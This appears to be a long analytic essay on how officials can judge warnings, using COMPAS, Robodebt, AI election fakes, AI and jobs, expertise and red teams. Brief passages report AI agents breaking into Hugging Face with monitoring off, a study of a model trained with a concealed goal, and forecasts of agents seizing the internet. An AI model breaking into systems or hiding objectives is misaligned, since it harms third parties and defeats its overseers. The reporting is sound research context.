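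The government resigned in January 2021, more than three years after the Ombudsman's report. Dutch News (2021) reported that the tax office had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters and that the government had pledged each family at least €30,000. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) said that tens of thousands of parents had been wrongly accused and that social workers had removed over 1,600 children from affected families. The 232 families in the Ombudsman's report were reliable evidence of a problem, even though their number gave little indication of how many people had been harmed.

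### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Defendants answer some of its 137 questions, and criminal records supply the rest. Its vendor, Northpointe, kept the exact calculation secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained scores for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) describe the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

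According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants had been labelled lower risk. The score's mistakes therefore tended to hurt Black defendants and favour white ones.

Northpointe replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also disputed the finding of bias. Lowenkamp worked for the office that administers the federal courts, but their statistical objection doesn't depend on who employed them and can be shown with two invented groups of 100 people.

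| | Group A: 50 reoffend | Group B: 40 reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk labels | 75 | 50 |
| People with a high-risk label who reoffend | 45 of 75 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| People with a low-risk label who reoffend | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk label | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

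Each label implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But a person who would not reoffend is nearly twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in Group A as in Group B, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica found. Adjusting the labels to give Group A the same error rates as Group B would violate Northpointe's standard, because a high-risk label would then mean a 69% chance of reoffending in Group A and 60% in Group B.

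Soon after the dispute began, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this conflict is general, as did Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in separate work. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of high-risk labels that turn out right, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then:

share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

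A risk score's high-risk labels may be correct equally often for two groups, and the score may miss the same share of reoffenders in each. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled high-risk has to differ between them, unless the score never gives that label to someone who won't reoffend.

ProPublica also made a mistake with its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changed the error rates that had caused the argument, so the mistake did not create the disparity.

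People can still dispute what the disparity showed. Differences in the groups' recorded reoffending rates could produce it without any racial bias in the score. But those rates count only crimes the police learned of, so heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could explain part of the difference. Statisticians can tell a court the drawbacks of each standard, but lawmakers and judges have to decide whether it matters more to avoid wrongly detaining harmless people or to have a score that means the same for everyone.

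No defendant could have discovered any of this from a single score. ProPublica had thousands of records, which let it measure the scale of the problem in one county unusually well for an outsider. Its evidence for the disparity was stronger than its evidence for the headline's charge of bias.

### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and said that AI was amplifying them. That month a political consultant arranged calls to New Hampshire voters in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Specialists were worried too. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in August that AI misinformation would "definitely impact" the American election, though nobody knew by how much (Farid and McIsaac, 2024, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation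 Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*). That forecast was almost certain to come true, because even one misled voter would fulfil it.

Warnings that AI disinformation would flood elections were wrong, as far as anyone can tell. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that half of the fakes it examined were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Carr and Köhler (2024) concluded in *AI-pocalypse Now* that AI disinformation was rarer and had less effect than many people had expected. Campaigns in Pakistan, Indonesia and India used AI more heavily, but mostly for things like giving a jailed candidate a voice or translating a speech.

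These reviews should not be relied on too heavily. The researchers who counted the 78 fakes had already predicted that there would be no misinformation apocalypse, so they were judging their own forecast. Their collection also could not include fakes that nobody recognised. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* agrees that the worst predictions failed, but says declaring that AI made no difference would be just as hasty, because researchers have too little data. Sixteen American states had also passed laws on AI in elections, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and it is hard to know whether the laws deterred anyone. Tools for making fakes have improved enormously since 2024, so that year's quiet elections are weak evidence about later ones.

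The New Hampshire calls were real and reporters were right to publicise them, but it was a mistake to treat one vivid case as a measure of how common or persuasive such fakes would be. Officials could still deal with particular fakes. The R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* generally opposes letting the government decide what is true in politics, but says officials were right to counter a false video about voting in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, because no rival campaign has a natural interest in defending election administration.

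### Jobs

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They meant that machines might become able to do the work, not that 47% of workers would lose their jobs, but people often quoted the number without that qualification. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Fairlie and Wu (2026) report in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that Bill Gates has voiced similar fears for young people, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

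Mass unemployment hasn't arrived, but the American job market in November 2026 was weaker than the 4.0% unemployment rate made it look. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the rate fell because people left the labour force, and that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

The best evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The gap remained when the researchers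 left out technology firms and allowed for interest rates, but it shrank when they allowed for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Fairlie and Wu looked for the effect in a national household survey and didn't find it. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high for the season, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This result and the payroll study's could both be correct, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a restaurant is not unemployed. The payroll study also reported a smaller gap in national surveys than in its payroll data.

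Another estimate, in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), puts the number of American white-collar jobs 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, below the pre-pandemic trend. That is a lot of people, but far fewer than the most alarming forecasts predicted. Amodei's five years don't end until 2030, so his warning could still prove right. For now, the evidence supports a narrower warning that AI may be making it harder for young people to get their first office job.

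A graduate who sends out 200 applications without getting an interview may notice weak hiring before it shows up in the statistics. But the graduate can't tell whether employers are using AI instead, still have too many staff from the pandemic hiring boom, or are holding back because of high interest rates. The researchers who estimated the 1.5 million shortfall say that all three may have contributed. Officials can act before settling the cause. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, which would help people regardless of why they were out of work. But he would pay for this out of the gains from AI, so the funding depends on AI raising productivity.

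## How to check a single warning

Anyone with a calculator could have found the fault in Robodebt, but most warnings about AI involve steps that an official without technical training can't check alone. The official therefore has to judge the people giving the warning as well as the claim. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two specialists who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence (including degrees and posts), their interests and biases, and their track records. An official can gather most of this evidence in a few days, but each kind can mislead.

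### Follow the argument as far as possible

The official should first get the claim in writing, with separate sentences for the mechanism, the forecast and the demand. When questioned, people tend to shift from the part they know to the part they fear, which is harder to do in writing.

Next, the official can send the mechanism to the strongest critic available and pass the reply back to the warner. Goldman noted that a novice who can't judge either side's premises can still notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other ignores them. He also cautioned that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone debates well.

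This step fails when the official can't follow the argument and counts that against the warner. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, went to the Securities and Exchange Commission six times with formulas and charts showing that Bernie Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, told Big Think that the lawyers Markopolos met didn't understand them. But they didn't need the formulas to check his claim. Bayesian Investor points out that many finance experts already disbelieved Madoff and could have suggested simpler ways to catch some of his lies. The commission's inspector general later found that its investigators had never confirmed with an outside party that Madoff's trades took place. It therefore helps to ask any warner what a non-specialist could check.

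### Find out what the warner is qualified to say

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with practitioners. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same seven questions, and nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers without names. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

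Many outside warners have never trained a model, but some know the field well second-hand. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. He led the team that explained to the public what the company's models do and what could go wrong with them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. Someone like Robinson can usually report correctly what the engineers believe and where they disagree, but can't run an experiment to settle their disagreements.

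An official can use Collins's test by asking an engineer from another department to talk to the warner for half an hour. It has to be a conversation, because a chatbot can now write competent answers for anybody. The test can't show whether the warner has picked up a group's mistakes along with its vocabulary. Josh Marshall, who founded Talking Points Memo and wrote the piece on Robinson, found Robinson worth hearing but suspected that it is hard to work anywhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions.

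### Is it wrong to judge outside one's own field?

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, argues on philosophical grounds against experts judging matters outside their training. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. When researchers' studies didn't find the benefits he claimed, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne argues that trespassers like Pauling lack either the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it, but keep giving opinions. Lacking the skill is the worse problem, because they may need that same skill to see their mistake.

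The usual reply is that AI risk belongs to no single field. For example, the claim that AI will help someone build a biological weapon and that governments will respond too slowly involves machine learning, biology and public administration. The head of an AI laboratory who makes this claim is speaking outside their own field on two of those three subjects. The economist Noah Smith raises a related objection in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If AI researchers alone decide what counts as knowing about AI, they can dismiss most of their critics as unqualified.

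Ballantyne agrees that research now crosses boundaries all the time, but concludes that nearly everyone should be more modest. Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders with relevant skills and evidence are justified in forming their own view more often than most philosophers have recognised, as long as they know when and to whom to defer.

Ballantyne's argument also has a gap that matters for AI. He allows people to dismiss astrology without studying it, on the grounds that astrologers' skills and evidence cannot reliably establish their claims. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* objects that this convinces only those who already think the field is worthless. Some machine-learning researchers think the study of AI takeover is worthless, and some people who study takeover think the same of the work of economists who expect AI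 to be an ordinary technology. The exemption would let both groups dismiss work they have not studied.

An official can list the steps in the mechanism the warning describes, the training needed to judge each one, and who with that training has checked it. The physicist Luis Alvarez had no background in palaeontology when he argued in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. But he worked with a geologist and two nuclear chemists, and their main evidence was an unusual amount of iridium in a layer of clay, which they had the training to measure. Listing steps this way doesn't work for any step that no field covers, such as predicting what a machine far cleverer than people would choose to do. It is better to leave the expert's name blank for such a step than to name someone from the closest field.

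### How far status predicts accuracy

A warner's standing among other experts is easy to check, since job titles and prizes are public. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman and colleagues (2011) tested whether such standing predicts how well experts perform. In a series of workshops, they asked specialists to predict how well they and their colleagues would do on a set of questions, then compared the predictions with how well each person did.

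The specialists' ratings of themselves and each other were a poor guide to who answered accurately, even though the specialists largely agreed about who was good. In three of the workshops, with between 13 and 24 people each, colleagues' ratings correlated with years of experience at 0.55, 0.49 and 0.51 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Self-ratings correlated even more strongly with colleagues' ratings, at 0.68 to 0.85.

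Two studies of other groups had similar results. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people estimated quantities related to the Great Barrier Reef. Professors and doctors did no better than people without those titles, and neither age nor type of employer made a clear difference. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. Burgman also worked on this study, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, examined 2,856 reviews by 306 people for a specialist journal, each scored for quality by an editor. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted good reviews.

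These studies don't show that credentials are worthless, because nearly everyone in them knew the subject and nobody compared them with laypeople. The results also come from judgments about reefs and manuscripts that could eventually be checked. They do weaken the case for believing whoever is most eminent. Mazur's finding that alarms from scientists at recognised institutions were more often true is consistent with this, because it concerns where a warning started, not the scientist's seniority. An official can use status to decide whom to invite, but should ignore it after that.

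### Count sources rather than supporters

A warning with 500 signatures may be no stronger than one with five, as Goldman showed. If a guru's followers believe everything the guru says, they would accept a false statement as readily as a true one. Each follower's agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and adds no evidence however many followers there are. Supporters add evidence only if they had some chance of noticing a mistake and saying so. Those who are partly independent add some, but less than fully independent supporters would.

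Marshall ran into this problem in October 2026. He had been writing sceptically about AI's "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or something as final), and a friend sent him a paper from RAND, a think tank with long-standing ties to the US government and military. The paper's main proposals were to establish that new AI systems are safe before companies build or widely release them, and to give public institutions a say in the decisions. Marshall called these proposals sensible in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*. But when he looked at the footnotes, he found that they overwhelmingly cited Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and institutes that have grown up around them.

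Two days earlier, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Marshall had named this circle the "REL nexus", for rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists. Roughly, rationalists try to reason more rigorously, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Marshall considers all three groups sloppy thinkers with questionable values, and he complained of "a real garbage-in, garbage-out problem".

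If he described the footnotes correctly, an official who had already heard from Bostrom and Yudkowsky shouldn't count the RAND paper as independent evidence of the danger, however different RAND's reputation is from theirs. The paper may add good reasoning of its own about policy, but on whether the risk exists, it would mostly repeat what the official already knew.

The footnotes don't show that the claims are false or that the people in the circle merely repeat one another. Their views differ too much for mere repetition. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten, whereas Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if companies carry on as they are. But they do share concepts and, in some cases, employers (Ord worked for years at the Oxford institute that Bostrom ran), so one mistake in the common framework could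 affect them all.

A list of citations also doesn't show why each work is cited. Authors cite work to define a term, credit an idea, express disagreement or support a factual claim, and the argument depends on the source only in the last case. A reviewer can check for this by choosing the two or three claims the recommendations depend on and following each citation back until it reaches somebody who observed or calculated something. If five footnotes lead to the same thought experiment, they count as one source. If one leads to the July break-in at Hugging Face, it doesn't matter much who wrote it up, because OpenAI has confirmed what its agents did.

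The same exercise can show that a recommendation does not depend on the disputed source. Marshall came close to saying this in his piece on Robinson later the same day. He wrote that people who disagree about superintelligence can agree that companies are behaving recklessly, and that the policy response is much the same whether the danger is built into the technology or comes from sloppy teams. Requiring a safety check before release is a reasonable response to the July incidents even without Bostrom's arguments. The case for banning superintelligence, however, depends heavily on arguments from the circle.

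An official who wants a second source could look at other work from RAND. Common Dreams (2025) carried an article in which a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND describe starting out as sceptics and working through for themselves how AI might cause human extinction. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts on which laws and policies would help. The survey gives their study a different basis from a reading list, but it is still worth asking how many of the 24 belong to the same circle. Funding can link people, as citations do. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. That doesn't show who paid for a particular paper, but RAND normally names the funder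 in the paper itself.

### Ask who gains, on both sides

On 11 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI agents could be capable of seizing large parts of the internet. Specht (2026), in *Who owns the AI alarm?*, asks who benefits when people believe this. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that warns about its own product can seem both powerful and responsible. The magazine Undark describes doomsaying as "great marketing."

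Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with warnings about future risks. Another suspicion is that alarm leads to rules that only the biggest firms can meet. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, thinks governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become an excuse to entrench American laboratories.

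The evidence for the charge that these warnings are marketing is mixed. After Amodei's essay, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed, an index of semiconductor shares fell more than 5% in a session and the investment company SoftBank lost more than 10%. Nvidia, which Anthropic was reportedly courting as an investor, lost 3%. A marketing campaign would not normally have that effect. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were also giving warnings years before Anthropic existed, so its interests can't explain where the idea came from, though they might explain why a company would repeat it. Newport, a computer scientist who expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", has talked to people connected with these companies and has come to think they mostly believe what they say about the future. He blames those beliefs for much of their recklessness.

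Other firms have at least as much to gain if people aren't worried about AI. Three days after the essay, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips used in data centres, took a call from President Trump at a technology conference and put it on speaker. Trump told the audience of investors and engineers that fears about AI were a "sick conspiracy" and that nobody would be allowed to slow data centres down.

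Campaigners have interests too, and not all of them are financial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area about how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. People whose friends, work and donors are all tied to a cause will find it hard to decide that the danger is small. *Expert Disagreement* (Sandman, 2017) lists money, ideology, peer pressure and the wish to stay consistent among the things that bias experts.

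An official should ask whether the person would have said the same thing if it were false. Huang would almost certainly call the danger nonsense either way, and a professional campaigner would almost certainly call it grave, so neither statement should change anyone's mind much. OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into another company is much stronger evidence, because the company would hardly have invented it. To persuade sceptics, Sandman advises finding an expert who leans the other way, and officials can do the same to test their own views. They can also take this step too far, because almost everyone who knows much about AI has some stake in it, and a source's interests are no reason to discount a document or measurement that others can check.

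### Track records and the signs of a Cassandra

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can get. Few people can follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but anyone can look up at the stated time. AI forecasts are often harder to check. Amodei's six to twelve months run from March to September 2027, but he said that agents could be capable of seizing much of the internet, and they might have that capability without anyone seeing them use it. An official should ask what observation by what date would count as a miss, and write down the answer. A record in one kind of forecast may also be weak evidence about another kind. Michael Levitt, for example, was right about China's epidemic but wrong about America's.

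Clarke and R.P. Eddy take a different approach in *Warnings* (2017), where they draw four groups of signs from their cases of ignored experts. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth.

| Group | Signs of a true warning that people may ignore |
|---|---|
| Warner | A recognised expert who works from data, feels responsible for acting and has usually not predicted a disaster before |
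| Decision maker | Has other plans, lacks the training to follow the evidence, or shares responsibility with too many people |
| Issue | Is complicated, has never happened before, sounds absurd or would require enormous change |
| Critics | Reject the warning out of hand, or take money to do so, without showing that the data are wrong |

MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reports that Clarke, speaking at an event, ruled out "any old person off the street" and said that the warning had to come from a recognised expert in the field. He added that Cassandras show their data to other experts and invite them to prove it wrong. That is a good test of character, but a warner can pass it and still be mistaken. Levitt's error, for example, was in what he inferred from his figures for deaths in China, not in the figures themselves.

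The deeper problem with two of the groups is that they include factors, such as a busy minister or an absurd-sounding issue, that make a warning more likely to be ignored but no more likely to be true. Even if AI were perfectly safe, a warning that it will kill everyone would describe something that has never happened, sound ridiculous to many people and require enormous change.

The authors applied their signs to living warners and chose Yudkowsky as their candidate on AI. He fits the profile badly because he had no recognised post in the field, had no data set, and had previously predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke wrote of their case studies of possible future disasters as a whole that governments were ignoring experts "who are very likely to be right". Events since then have supported part of Yudkowsky's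 warning, but that is little evidence that the signs work if the authors set them aside to choose him.

They also misjudged what other experts believed. Bayesian Investor, who thought they described Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well, pointed out that they had claimed nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, when fewer than half did. Clarke said at MIT that the consensus forecast for sea-level rise by 2100 was three metres, roughly three times the top of the UN climate panel's range at the time. Officials should look up a survey before accepting anyone's claim about what experts think.

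Clarke and Eddy also drew their signs from warners chosen because they had been right, so nobody can tell from the book how many mistaken warners would show the same signs. Bayesian Investor applied the signs to the warnings about Madoff, one of the book's own examples of a correct warning, and concluded that those warnings would have received rather low priority. For several other cases, the answer was "maybe".

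### A checklist, applied to David Robinson

Robinson's warning is a good test case because he had no standing as an AI researcher but worked close to people who did. The middle column relies on Marshall's account of him.

| Check | Robinson's warning | What to ask him next |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | Nobody can safely dismiss the arguments for catastrophic risk, and governments should regulate advanced AI as they do aviation or nuclear power. He gives no probability or date. | Which catastrophe, and how would it start? |
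| Can critics answer the mechanism? | There is too little detail to send to a critic. | What is one failure he saw, and how did OpenAI explain it? |
| What is he qualified to say? | He can describe what OpenAI knew about its models and told the public. He can't assess the engineering himself. | Will he talk to a government engineer? |
| Where does the belief come from? | He joined in 2023 as a sceptic from outside the rationalist circle, then spent three years among people who take the risk seriously. | What did he see himself, and what did colleagues tell him? |
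| Do other experts rate him? | Marshall does, but he is a journalist. | Which former colleagues disagree with him? |
| Who gains? | He gave up his job and attracted publicity by announcing it in *The Atlantic*. | Does he own OpenAI shares, or have a new employer or a book contract? |
| What is his track record? | He has no scored forecasts. | What does he expect to happen by the end of 2027? |

The most important check here is where Robinson's belief comes from. Marshall values Robinson's opinion because he came to it despite his initial views, which is a fair reason to listen. But three years of lunches with worried colleagues could have changed his mind whether or not they were right, so his opinion alone should raise an official's estimate of the risk of catastrophe only slightly. His account of how OpenAI wrote its safety documents could be much more valuable, and the official can check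 it against the drafts if the company hands them over.

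## Red teams

Officials can check a warning's source to judge whether it deserves attention, but to learn whether the harm could happen, someone has to look for it deliberately. A red team does this either by challenging people's beliefs or by attacking a machine.

### Attacking a belief and attacking a system

In the military, red teaming usually means rigorously analysing and challenging an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026). Team members read documents, question the people who wrote them, and report which assumptions are weak.

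In computer security, a red team attacks a working system and tries to make it do what its makers say it won't. If the team succeeds, it has a record of a failure that other engineers can reproduce. AI companies mostly use the term this way, so a company that has "red-teamed" a model has probably had people try to get forbidden answers out of it. It may not have had anyone challenge its belief that its safety plan will work.

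An official may need both testers and people who question the whole plan. Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, testers might have found the agents' way onto the internet, but only someone questioning the plan itself would have asked why the monitoring was off.

### Using a red team on an outside warning

Suppose a department plans to let an AI agent process benefit claims, and a campaign group warns that the agent will cut off people who have done nothing wrong. The department thinks its safeguards are adequate. No single test could disprove that, so officials first have to break it into specific claims that can be tested.

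| Official claim | How the red team attacks it | Finding that changes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't stop a payment without a caseworker's approval | Testers submit invented claims to a copy of the system | It stops one payment without approval: the launch waits for a repair |
| Caseworkers catch the agent's mistakes | Testers slip 100 wrong recommendations into caseworkers' normal work | Caseworkers approve more than five: a second person checks every refusal |
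| The department restores wrongly stopped payments within three days | Reviewers time past appeals | More than one appeal in ten takes longer: the agent may flag claims but not stop payments |

The office should agree on the last column before the work starts, because people who have spent two years on a project will find reasons to dismiss a bad result.

The red team's members should come from outside the office that runs the project, and that office shouldn't decide whether they get another contract. The campaign group can help choose the claims to attack, but it has an interest in the result, so it shouldn't be the only judge of it.

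The team also needs access to the system, its records and the staff. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. One failure is limited evidence, but a department should expect to learn little from a red team that can use only the public website.

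Finally, the office has to reply in writing. For each finding, a named official either accepts it on the office's behalf and says what will change and by when, or explains why the team is wrong. Without a reply, the office can ignore the report and still truthfully say that the project went through a red team.

### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found

British pandemic planners had plenty of expert advice before 2020, but hardly anyone attacked it in this way. In *Module 1*, her first report (July 2024), the Inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, identified three areas in which ministers, officials and their advisers had settled on a wrong view. They thought the country was well prepared. They prepared only for influenza and assumed that this would do for any pandemic. They gave little thought in advance to whether measures such as lockdowns would work.

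The UK government had some good reasons for confidence. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked the UK second overall and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, testified that people had assured him the UK was among the countries best placed to cope. Yet Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, had only ever planned for numbers in the low hundreds. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed a mass response with the health secretary.

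Many witnesses blamed groupthink, a tendency for people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. They included the former prime minister David Cameron and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. Two witnesses rejected the explanation, including the head of the agency that replaced Public Health England. Hallett accepted that groupthink was partly responsible, but pointed out that the word describes an outcome without explaining it. The explanation also suits former ministers, because it spreads the blame widely. Hallett put the main responsibility on those who had led the organisations in charge of preparing for emergencies.

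Part of the explanation was how officials asked for advice. Scientific committees mostly answered the questions departments gave them. Whitty said he would have been very surprised if, between emergencies, a committee had raised anything as drastic as a lockdown without a senior politician asking. From 2014, outside groups challenged some of the government's risk assessments, but members of at least one had little say in what they examined. A red team that can't choose its own questions will probably miss the same risks as the office it advises.

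Hallett's best example of a useful challenge came from Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, during Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic. Officials asked him to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, supposedly to save more lives. He refused, and they wrote new rules for making such decisions. Hallett thought Hunt helped because he wasn't an expert. Red teams should likewise include people who know little about the subject but are good at finding holes in an argument, alongside specialists who can follow the material.

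Cygnus also complicates the case for red teams. The exercise produced 22 lessons, and 14 were still incomplete across the UK in June 2020, months into the pandemic. A red team would have added to the list, but officials already knew about many of the weaknesses and had not fixed them, partly because they had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

Hallett recommended that all four UK governments regularly use red teams to challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind their plans for national emergencies. She wanted the teams to come from outside government and the Civil Service, and she wanted ministers to hear their views. She also wanted an outside team to challenge the planning of future pandemic exercises.

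### What the government did next

In January 2025 the UK Government agreed that red teams were effective. Much of its reply described work already under way, such as a Ministry of Defence team that brings together red teamers from across government and training that had reached more than 680 civil servants. It also promised a stronger central red-teaming service and eight permanent groups of experts to challenge the national risk assessment. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* described ministers as non-committal about external teams.

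In 2026 a dedicated red team challenged the government's assessment of whether it could cope with the worst emergencies it plans for. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), this was the first such team, it covered all 23 types of emergency response, and the government is now acting on the findings. The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell how rigorously the team tested it. The UK Government (2025), in an update on its response to the Inquiry, had promised that by autumn 2026 the Government Office for Science would lead a broader service that departments could ask to test their plans.

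Ministers declined to create the new statutory body that Hallett also wanted, and offered panels of outside experts to examine preparations for each of the gravest risks. Someone from outside government will chair each panel, and the government will publish the panel's recommendations and what officials did about them, unless the material is secret. That is close to the written reply a red team needs. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) reports that outside experts carried out a structured review in a December 2025 pilot. The panels were due to start work in April 2026, but in July the Cabinet Office still described the full programme as yet to come. Scotland itself seems to have made less progress. By January 2026 the Scottish Government could cite continued work with the UK government on red teaming and a series of workshops with academics and others.

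Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who publicly criticised British Covid policy, think Hallett's recommendation contradicts itself. In Trust the Evidence's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, they ask how governments can introduce red teams "in the Civil Service" and also bring them in from outside. They doubt that the teams will ever do the job properly, and say the establishment would treat any that did as a nuisance.

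The wording can be read sensibly, since outsiders can come in to examine civil servants' work, and elsewhere Hallett defines a red team as external to the structures it reviews. But she left room for confusion, and the government has used it. A service run by the Government Office for Science is outside the department whose plan it attacks, but it is still inside the government. For a routine plan, that may be enough distance. If a warning is about something the whole government wants, such as rapid adoption of AI, an internal team may share the belief it is supposed to attack. (The Inquiry later recommended a register of experts willing to advise in emergencies, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, and a similar list could supply outside members.)

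### Team B and the airport testers

Outsiders can still get things badly wrong. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) let three outside panels, together called Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength using the same secret evidence its own analysts had. There was good reason to try this, because American analysts in the 1960s had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. It accused the agency of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and concluded that the Soviets were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

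The panel overstated much of what it described. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the declassified report, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993 that the real number was 235. The panel also looked for a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound. It found no evidence of one, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. This reasoning can't be proved wrong, because finding a weapon and not finding it both count as signs of danger.

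The organisers had deliberately picked people known to take a gloomier view than the CIA, and the Senate's intelligence committee later complained that the panel represented only one part of the range of opinion. Pipes defended the panel in *Commentary* in 1986. He had a point about method, since intelligence analysts make a mistake when they assume that an opponent thinks as they do. But being right about that did not ensure that the panel counted the bombers accurately.

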